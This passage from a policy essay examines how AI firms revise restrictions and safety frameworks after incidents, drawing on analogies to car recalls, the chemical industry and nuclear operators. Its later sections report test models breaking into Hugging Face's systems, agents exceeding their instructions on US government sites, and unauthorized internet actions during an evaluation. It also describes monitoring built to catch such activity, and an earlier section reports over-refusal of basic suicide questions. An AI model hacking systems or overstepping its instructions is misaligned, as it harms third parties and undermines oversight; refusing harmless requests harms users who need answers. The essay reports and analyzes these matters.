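Police referrals are a more serious intrusion. To support its claim that referrals help, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in detention before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is harder to tell whether a user was planning violence, writing a story, or in a conversation that the chatbot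 helped escalate.

OpenAI used to raise this concern itself. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it defended its threshold partly by saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company still argues in court that it had no legal duty to warn anyone before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI can consistently hold that it may alert the police but does not have to, and this position leaves it free to change its criteria again.

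### Refusals and people in distress

Critics of the new restrictions worry that a chatbot that refuses to talk or ends the conversation may leave someone without help when they most need it. In the RAND study, Gemini was the least likely to answer any question about suicide directly, even a request for basic statistics. It would score well on a test that counts only harmful replies, but a worried parent or a student might need the answer, and a person who is turned away may ask a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

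The families suing OpenAI mostly make the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT kept talking when it should have stopped. OpenAI tries to avoid choosing between continuing and ending a conversation. It says it trains ChatGPT to calm the situation, offer local crisis services, and encourage people to contact a professional or someone they trust. Its October 2026 rule on violence goes further and allows ChatGPT to end a conversation. The rule still permits questions about how attacks affect victims and how to recognize warning signs.

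A ban raises the same problem on a larger scale. Some teenagers had become deeply attached to their characters, and Character.AI phased out teenagers' access over four weeks. OpenAI rejects banning teenagers from AI. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping them off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity.

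That figure is a good argument for giving teenagers a homework helper, but it does not show whether the same product should discuss suicide or romance with a 14-year-old. Meta separated the two uses when it suspended teenagers' access to its characters but let them keep the assistant. OpenAI has one product for both, and Mathias Habib's father says his son, too, first used it for schoolwork.

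## Why do first movers and followers respond differently?

Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI faced similar accusations involving teenagers, but Character.AI was the first to bar teenagers from a main feature, Meta followed about three months later, and OpenAI rejected a ban. The responses differed partly because what a company loses by adopting a restriction depends on whether its rivals already have it.

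### Three ways to be first

A company can be first to market, first to be exposed by an incident, or first to adopt a restriction, and each position gives it a different incentive.

The first company to market wants to keep its lead and its rivals want to catch up, so both have a reason to keep restrictions light. Google announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, with an advertisement that contained an error.

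The company involved in the incident already has reporters, regulators and lawyers looking at it. It may lose some users if it adds a restriction, but delay also harms it because every further case looks like negligence.

The first mover is the first company to adopt a given restriction after an incident, and is not necessarily the exposed company. It may get credit and a say in the rule regulators later write, but its users can leave for a rival without the restriction.

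A company that is not exposed by an incident can follow the exposed company or try to distance itself from it. After the fatal Uber crash in March 2018, Uber, the exposed company, stopped its tests. Toyota and Nvidia, whose test cars were not involved, suspended their own tests on public roads within about ten days. Toyota said the crash might have an emotional effect on its test drivers. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the field, continued its tests, and its chief executive said its car would have handled the situation. Waymo began charging for rides that December.

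### Car recalls come in clusters

The best data on the timing of such decisions comes from car recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 3,117 US recalls from 1966 to 2013 to find out whether one company's recall leads others to announce theirs, and whether investors treat the first company differently.

They identified clusters with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. In the recall version, the rate of recalls on day t is

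b + Σ θe^(−ω(t − s))

The background rate, b, depends on the manufacturer, the calendar quarter and features of the car model such as its age. Each recent recall by another company, on day s, adds θ to the rate, and this increase fades at speed ω.

Suppose a company has a 2% background chance of announcing a recall on any day. A rival's recall adds three percentage points, and this extra chance halves every five days. Five days after the rival's recall, the company's total chance is 3.5%, of which 1.5 points come from the rival. If the company announces a recall that day, then under the model, the probability that the rival's recall triggered it is 43% (1.5 divided by 3.5). The true rates were unknown, so the researchers started with random guesses about which recalls were triggered, estimated the rates from those guesses, used the rates to improve the guesses, and repeated the process until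 the results settled.

By this method, 73% of the recalls belonged to clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, and an average of 7.6 recalls followed the leading one. The stock market penalty for a leading recall was up to 67% larger than for a following one. The followers' advantage shrank as time passed after the leading recall, and the leader's penalty was larger after a longer period without recalls.

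Companies that issued a recall first lost less than 1% of their share value on average, and 20 days after the announcement the gap between leaders and followers was no longer statistically significant.

At least one follower recalled the same type of component as the leader in only about 30% of the clusters, so most clusters did not result from several carmakers buying the same faulty part. A brake recall at one company might be followed by a seat-belt recall at another, as we would expect if companies release bad news when someone else already has the public's attention.

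### When waiting pays

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the clusters with a model of two companies that each have a defective product on the market. Each period, a company can announce a recall or wait. Waiting gives the rival a chance to go first and take the larger penalty, but the cost of leaving the product on the market grows.

In an example with invented costs, the first company to announce loses $100 million and the second loses $60 million. If one of them thinks its rival has a 25% chance of announcing within the next month, waiting that month saves it an average of $10 million, which is 25% of the $40 million difference. Meanwhile, lawsuits and warranty claims cost it $3 million in the first month, $6 million in the second, and so on.

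| Month | Expected saving from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice if the rival has not announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 million | $3 million | Wait |
| 2 | $10 million | $6 million | Wait |
| 3 | $10 million | $9 million | Wait |
| 4 | $10 million | $12 million | Announce |

If the rival announces at any point, the company should follow at once, because further delay adds costs and the follower's advantage is shrinking.

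Waiting is worthwhile only if the company expects a rival to announce first. If it thought the rival had a 5% chance of announcing, the expected saving from waiting would be only $2 million, so it should announce in the first month.

The company also counts only the costs it expects to pay. Suppose the defect does $15 million of harm to drivers in the first month, but few of them can trace their injuries to it, so the company expects to pay only $3 million. It will wait, although drivers would be much better off with an immediate recall. If a journalist then exposes the defect and the company expects to pay the full $15 million, waiting no longer makes sense. Publicity can therefore change the company's decision without changing anyone's values.

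#### Doubts about the followers' advantage

Followers may lose more market value than the reaction to their own announcements suggests. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites older research in which General Motors lost more than the recalling company when Ford or Chrysler announced a recall. If investors mark down the whole industry after the first recall, a follower loses value before it announces anything, and the drop after its own announcement will understate its total loss.

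The statistical model also cannot show companies' motives. A rival's recall may prompt engineers to inspect their own company's cars and find other defects sooner. That would be good for safety, and it would produce clusters of recalls even if no company were trying to hide its recall among others.

#### What may not carry over to AI

OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI had no publicly traded shares when their best-known incidents happened. Their investors could still punish them at the next funding round, but outsiders cannot measure investors' reactions day by day.

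Carmakers and AI companies also have different legal duties. A US carmaker that identifies a safety defect must report it to the regulator within five working days and offer a free remedy. An AI company can often change a filter without telling anyone, or decide not to change it.

The most important difference between carmakers and AI companies is probably how customers see the fix. Drivers want working brakes, so a repair does not send them to another manufacturer. Restricting a chatbot removes something some users want, and they can quickly switch to a rival's app. An AI company may therefore have more reason to wait than a carmaker, because moving first risks losing customers as well as drawing attention.

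### When one failure harms everyone

In the recall model, a rival's bad news gives a company cover. It can also be a threat, because the public often cannot tell the companies in an industry apart. Researchers call this a shared reputation, or a reputation commons. As with a fishing ground, one careless company can damage it for everyone else in the industry.

Barnett and King measured the damage in the US chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The researchers studied 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and looked at the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each.

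Before the Bhopal disaster, an accident at one company cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value on average. Afterward, the average loss rose to about 1.1%, because even an ordinary accident reminded investors of the catastrophe.

The chemical industry responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that its main US trade association made a condition of membership. From 1990 on, an average accident did negligible harm to other companies, because accidents at member companies no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much. Barnett and King credit the members' openness. Members gave local people plant tours and explained the risks in advance, so a later accident was less of a surprise.

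Public concern might have faded by the 1990s anyway. Barnett and King tested for this and found no significant effect of time since Bhopal, but a before-and-after comparison of one industry cannot rule out every other change in those years as an explanation.

Members of Responsible Care were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members were. A company could therefore stay out, save the expense, and still benefit from the industry's better reputation.

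#### Did the members become cleaner?

An industry program can repair the industry's reputation without changing how its plants operate. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of such a program's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

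Responsible Care asked companies to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

The members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. In one analysis, they then improved more slowly than non-members. Another analysis looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving and found no significant difference, but few companies did either during the period, so the test was weak. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the program caused none of it.

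Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that the first comparison could make the program look worse than it was, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help. They corrected for this by using pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Even after this correction, members did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to similar plants, and on some measures it rose by 7–9%.

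The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Members may have worked hardest to prevent explosions because explosions make the news far more often than steady emissions, and so do more damage to the members' shared reputation. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

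From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get independent certification, but this did not obviously help. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. An auditor can check whether a company has the required procedures, but that does little if the procedures are weak or if failing the audit has no consequences.

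### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities gave more power to their own program, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's founding chairman explained the motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant against standards that often exceed the legal ones. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and, if necessary, to its board, and the last step is to suspend the member (INPO, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, 2007). INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance, and the industry's collective insurer can read the inspection reports.

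INPO can turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission for enforcement. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

According to INPO, the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none by 2007. The rate of industrial accidents among staff fell to a seventh of its earlier level. Government regulation and operating experience also affected safety over those years, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that companies set up these programs because they share a reputation, and that penalties determine whether the laggards comply.

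Newcomers can still weaken such a system. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but that several reactor startups are balking at joining. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one was in INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the startups said it was too early to commit fully. A startup without a working reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with a dozen reactors does, but an accident the startup later caused could hurt every company in the industry.

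AI companies also share a reputation, at least with regulators. After the leak of Meta's chatbot standards, the attorneys general wrote to the whole industry. However, AI companies compete much more directly than the utilities did, and no insurer can stop them from operating.

AI companies' joint promises so far look more like Responsible Care. In February 2024, a month after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. By signing together, the companies avoided the first mover's problem, but the accord was voluntary and set no penalties, so a company that did little afterward faced no sanction from the others.

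### Police facial recognition

Over four days in June 2020, three large companies announced limits on police use of facial recognition. These limits have one of the longest public records of any AI restrictions. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd in May, setting off protests against racism in policing. No new failure of facial recognition prompted the announcements.

The proposal was old, as Kingdon would have predicted. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been campaigning against police use of Amazon's Rekognition software, and in 2018 it tested the software on photographs of members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with people in a set of arrest photos. Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit the same year.

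| Date in 2020 | Company | Restriction | Later developments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 8 | IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition to any customer | Won a British government biometrics contract that included facial recognition, reported in 2023 |
| June 10 | Amazon | Barred police from using Rekognition's facial recognition for one year | Extended the ban "until further notice" in May 2021 |
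| June 11 | Microsoft | Said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it | Added a similar ban to its Azure OpenAI service in 2024 |

IBM's restriction was the broadest, since it covered a product rather than a type of customer. IBM probably lost little revenue from it, because it was a minor supplier of facial recognition. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police departments, so it lost no existing business there by promising not to. Amazon had known police customers and gave up the most, but only for a year at first. It also let organizations that look for trafficking victims and missing children keep using the software.

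The announcements came too close together for the followers to have seen how customers or investors would treat IBM. But they knew that they would not be alone and that saying nothing would now draw attention. Each company could also set its own terms, so the three restrictions sounded similar but covered different things.

#### What became of the limits

Gaps in the companies' promises later allowed related government work. IBM's British contract, worth about £54.7 million, was for a platform that would serve immigration officials and police. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the platform was neither general-purpose facial recognition nor a tool for mass surveillance. In January 2024, a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project starting to use Rekognition to search images and video for items such as weapons. The entry did not establish that the FBI was matching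 faces, but it showed that a ban on one police use still allowed others.

Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions outlasted the protests, and both companies extended them. The restrictions held up better than many emergency measures do, which may be partly because the federal law Microsoft was waiting for had not been passed. It probably also helped that police facial recognition was a small part of each company's business.

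The limits did much less to reduce police use of facial recognition, because specialist suppliers stayed in the market. Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, said in June 2020 that it would continue to serve the police. In 2023, it told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. Nobody has shown how many of those searches would have gone to Amazon or IBM, so we can't tell from this figure how much Clearview gained from their withdrawal.

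The first widely reported wrongful arrest based on facial recognition became public on June 24, 2020, two weeks after IBM's announcement. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, that January after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo with an image of a shoplifter. The software in this case, the best-known failure, came from NEC and Rank One Computing, which were not among the companies that had adopted the restrictions.

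A 2024 court settlement addressed that failure more directly. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on facial recognition results. The rule applies to the police, so it holds whichever company supplies the software.

IBM was not clearly the first mover either. Google had said in December 2018 that it would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. In June 2019, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, decided not to put facial recognition in them, on the advice of its ethics board. Neither decision set off a cluster of announcements like the one in 2020. Axon's decision was also not permanent, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its cameras with facial recognition.

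### Do AI companies copy restrictions or exploit them?

Outside facial recognition, the evidence comes mostly from a handful of cases. In January 2023, people used a new voice-cloning tool from the startup ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to read hateful texts. ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers, as xAI would later do with Grok's image tools. Two years later, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone without consent. Descript and Resemble AI had made it harder. Competitors had not converged on a strong rule, and ElevenLabs, the first to face a public incident, was not the strictest.

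Some companies have loosened a restriction after users objected or a rival offered more. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 with a waiting list and a ban on uploading realistic faces. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could download and run with few limits. In September, OpenAI allowed users to edit faces and dropped the waiting list. OpenAI credited better safety systems, which may have been a reason, but the timing suggests that competition also mattered.

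Stability AI had the same trouble in November 2022, when it released a second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data from which it had filtered sexual images. Users complained that the new model was worse, including at drawing people. Within two weeks, the company released another version with a looser filter. It was competing mainly with its own earlier model, which users had already downloaded.

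Replika, a companion chatbot, shows what can happen when only one company in a market restricts a popular feature. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The company then removed erotic conversations for users everywhere. Many protested, and some turned to rival apps. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

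None of these cases includes figures on customers lost to less restrictive rivals. The most serious accusation of this kind is the two states' unproven claim about why Grok lacked safeguards.

Protections for teenagers spread further than any of these restrictions. The companies may have copied one another, but they also faced the same FTC inquiry and California law, and they could not expect to avoid either by waiting for rivals to act first.

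## Do incidents change policies on catastrophic risk?

Safety frameworks mostly cover catastrophes that have not happened, so companies long had few incidents to respond to. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Eleven revisions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and had revised it eight times by July 8, 2026, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. Google DeepMind published the first three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, February 4, 2025, and September 22, 2025.

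| Revision | Effect on commitments | Company's stated reason | Prominent AI incident in the months before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Mixed: less frequent evaluations, but a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A year's experience with the policy | Fake images of politicians made with Grok |
| Google 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Tighter: recommended security levels and a plan for deceptive models | Experience with Gemini 2.0 and expert advice | A man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives |
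| Anthropic 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Clarification | The Las Vegas explosion |
| OpenAI 2, April 15, 2025 | Mostly looser: no persuasion category, and more room to match rivals | Sharper focus and clearer guidance | The Las Vegas explosion |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Looser: no required protection against sophisticated insiders | The danger did not justify it | The sycophantic GPT-4o update |
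| Google 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Tighter: a new threshold for harmful manipulation | Research and experience | The Raine lawsuit |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | One company cannot make the industry safe | Grok's sexualized images |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April 2 to July 8, 2026 | Mixed, mostly small | Questions from readers and internal discussion | Reports on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account |

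The timing of the revisions is very weak evidence that incidents caused them, even though all eleven followed a prominent incident. If six AI incidents a year became famous at random times, the chance that at least one fell in the three months before any given date would be about 78%, so eight or nine of the eleven revisions would follow an incident by coincidence alone. The revisions' content is better evidence, and few of them address anything that had gone wrong in public.

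A more relevant incident also had no visible effect. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Three months later, the company loosened its central promise about pausing.

The sizes of the revisions loosely fit punctuated equilibrium. Anthropic made one complete rewrite, one other large revision and six smaller ones, and the rewrite came after more than nine months without a revision. But eleven revisions are far too few to establish a distribution, whereas the budget studies had thousands of yearly changes. The revisions are also not independent, since Anthropic used some of the later ones to clarify its own rewrite. The size of a change is also a matter of judgment. Version 2.2, for example, amended a footnote, but that footnote determined whom Anthropic had to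 defend its models against.

#### Experience, new models and political deadlines

Some revisions have more convincing explanations than an incident. Before releasing version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the earlier version. It found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It made these changes without a public failure, although a company that reviews its own compliance has an interest in finding its rules too strict.

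Version 2.2 looks like preparation for a new model. Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before first applying the standard, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. The argument may be right, but it is less credible from a company about to be bound by the rule.

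The first two versions of Google's safety framework each appeared within a week of an international AI summit, the first in Seoul and the second in Paris. In Seoul, companies had agreed to publish such frameworks by the Paris summit. Governments have since written similar duties into law, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a basis for those laws.

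#### OpenAI's 2025 revision

Competition was the clearest influence on OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, when its previous limit was "medium". The second change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework already based release decisions on a model's risk after safeguards.

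OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing because the old framework's highest level had covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

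Ten days after removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. Flattery is similar enough to persuasion that, if OpenAI revised its framework in response to incidents, it might have restored the category. Instead, it added sycophancy to its ordinary release tests. Google added manipulation to its own framework that September, so companies exposed to the same news drew different conclusions from it.

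### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was based on a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, regardless of what anyone else did. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so the rewrite was a response to a possible future rather than to an event.

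Whether the argument works depends on how rivals would react. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from 5 points to 4, but the rivals may gain customers, researchers and influence that increase the risk from their models. The pause makes the world safer as long as that increase is less than 1 point. Nobody has measured how large the increase would be, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to assume it is large.

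Anthropic now commits to delay in two cases. If it is clearly ahead in building what it calls a "highly capable" model, it must delay until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have effective safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The policy requires no delay in the most likely case, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause then, and it made its freedom to pause explicit in version 3.1.

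Other parts of the rewrite are stricter. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals, and outside experts must review the reports on highly capable models. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the reviewers. The company thus replaced a promise to stop with promises to explain itself, which are easier to keep and easier for outsiders to check.

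As an explanation, competition fits the text of the rewrite much better than government pressure does. In the same week, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude, but that dispute was about what a customer could do with a released model, and Anthropic refused to give way.

#### A threshold that Anthropic crossed in November

New capabilities can trigger parts of a framework without any incident. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year (nine times nine), not 18-fold.

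On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

Five days before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The assessment may have influenced Anthropic's decision, and so may the company's legal duty not to mislead investors before its stock market listing. Public alarm is the least likely explanation, because the threshold concerns something few people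 outside the industry can see.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence so far that an incident can affect precautions against catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack was one of several warnings. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests that July, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on the internet without authorization during a routine evaluation.

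On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios said this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model's development specifically over hacking.

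Eleven days later, OpenAI made a broader announcement in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks while it secured its research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Sam Altman said new models were still coming soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

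#### Incident or capability?

OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for the changes. It said that Astra took no part in the attack, which makes the two reasons easier to separate. The framework would have required extra safeguards for Astra even without the attack. The attack better explains the changes to monitoring, because they covered many other models. Liu reports that every training run or evaluation with tools now needs a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, if the model is at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above.

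Competition cannot easily explain the pause, because a company in OpenAI's position would normally want to train faster. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic.

Skeptics quoted by Liu suggested instead that a lab could cite safety to hide a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot rule this out. However, OpenAI described a monitoring system that it estimated adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. A lab would not need a system that uses so much computing just for a cover story, although this estimate also comes only from OpenAI.

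OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the critical threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and then released the model.

A second pause followed on September 25, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while searching federal websites. In one case the agents found keys for developers on a Department of Education site. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Neither case appeared to involve nonpublic information. OpenAI halted training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

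The September pause is easier to attribute to an incident, because OpenAI announced no new capability finding with it. But lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace, so the disclosure may have affected when OpenAI paused more than whether it did.

Neither pause came with a new version of the company's framework. OpenAI was still relying on the text it had adopted in April 2025, and Anthropic has not revised its policy since the summer's attacks became public. A framework is meant to set out in advance what a company will do when a danger appears, so the company can act without revising it. The revision histories therefore understate how much incidents affect companies' behavior, but they do show that public incidents have rarely led companies to rewrite their frameworks.

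### The export-control order

The US government changed what Anthropic could offer faster than any revision of the company's own policy had. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the resulting arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, although a presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

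Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its policy a week after the models returned. The five changes it listed cover matters such as how to define the research threshold and how many employees see the full Risk Reports, and none refers to the order. The order overrode Anthropic's judgment about a release without visibly changing how the company makes such judgments. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, so other companies could not easily learn from the case what would prevent another order.

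By September, the White House preferred voluntary promises. Four days after OpenAI's second pause, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, which gave the companies a reason to make their own safety arrangements look sufficient.

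### The dismissals and the embedded evaluators

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

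The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Both accounts come from the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both may be partly true, since talking to an outside evaluator can help safety and also break a confidentiality rule. Without seeing the messages and the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the rule fairly.

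Two companies then gave outside evaluators more access:

- On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.
- In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

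The dismissals had some features of a focusing event inside the industry, since they were sudden, affected a definable community of researchers, and drew attention to how much a company controls what evaluators learn. But the order of events is weak evidence that they led to embedded evaluators, because that proposal was older. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators in an essay earlier that fall, and that the White House accord of September 29 advocated similar steps. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as the leader, but six days would have been very little time to negotiate such an arrangement from nothing.

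The dismissals could more plausibly have affected OpenAI, which announced its agreements about five weeks later. Restoring trust with METR would have been a good reason to sign one. But OpenAI could also have been responding to the accord, Anthropic's example, or the summer's incidents, including Transluce's report that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. Draft contracts from before October 9 would show whether the talks had already begun.

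Earlier staff protests had limited effects on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI set up a board committee on safety within two weeks, but it did not revise the framework until eleven months later, when it loosened parts of it.

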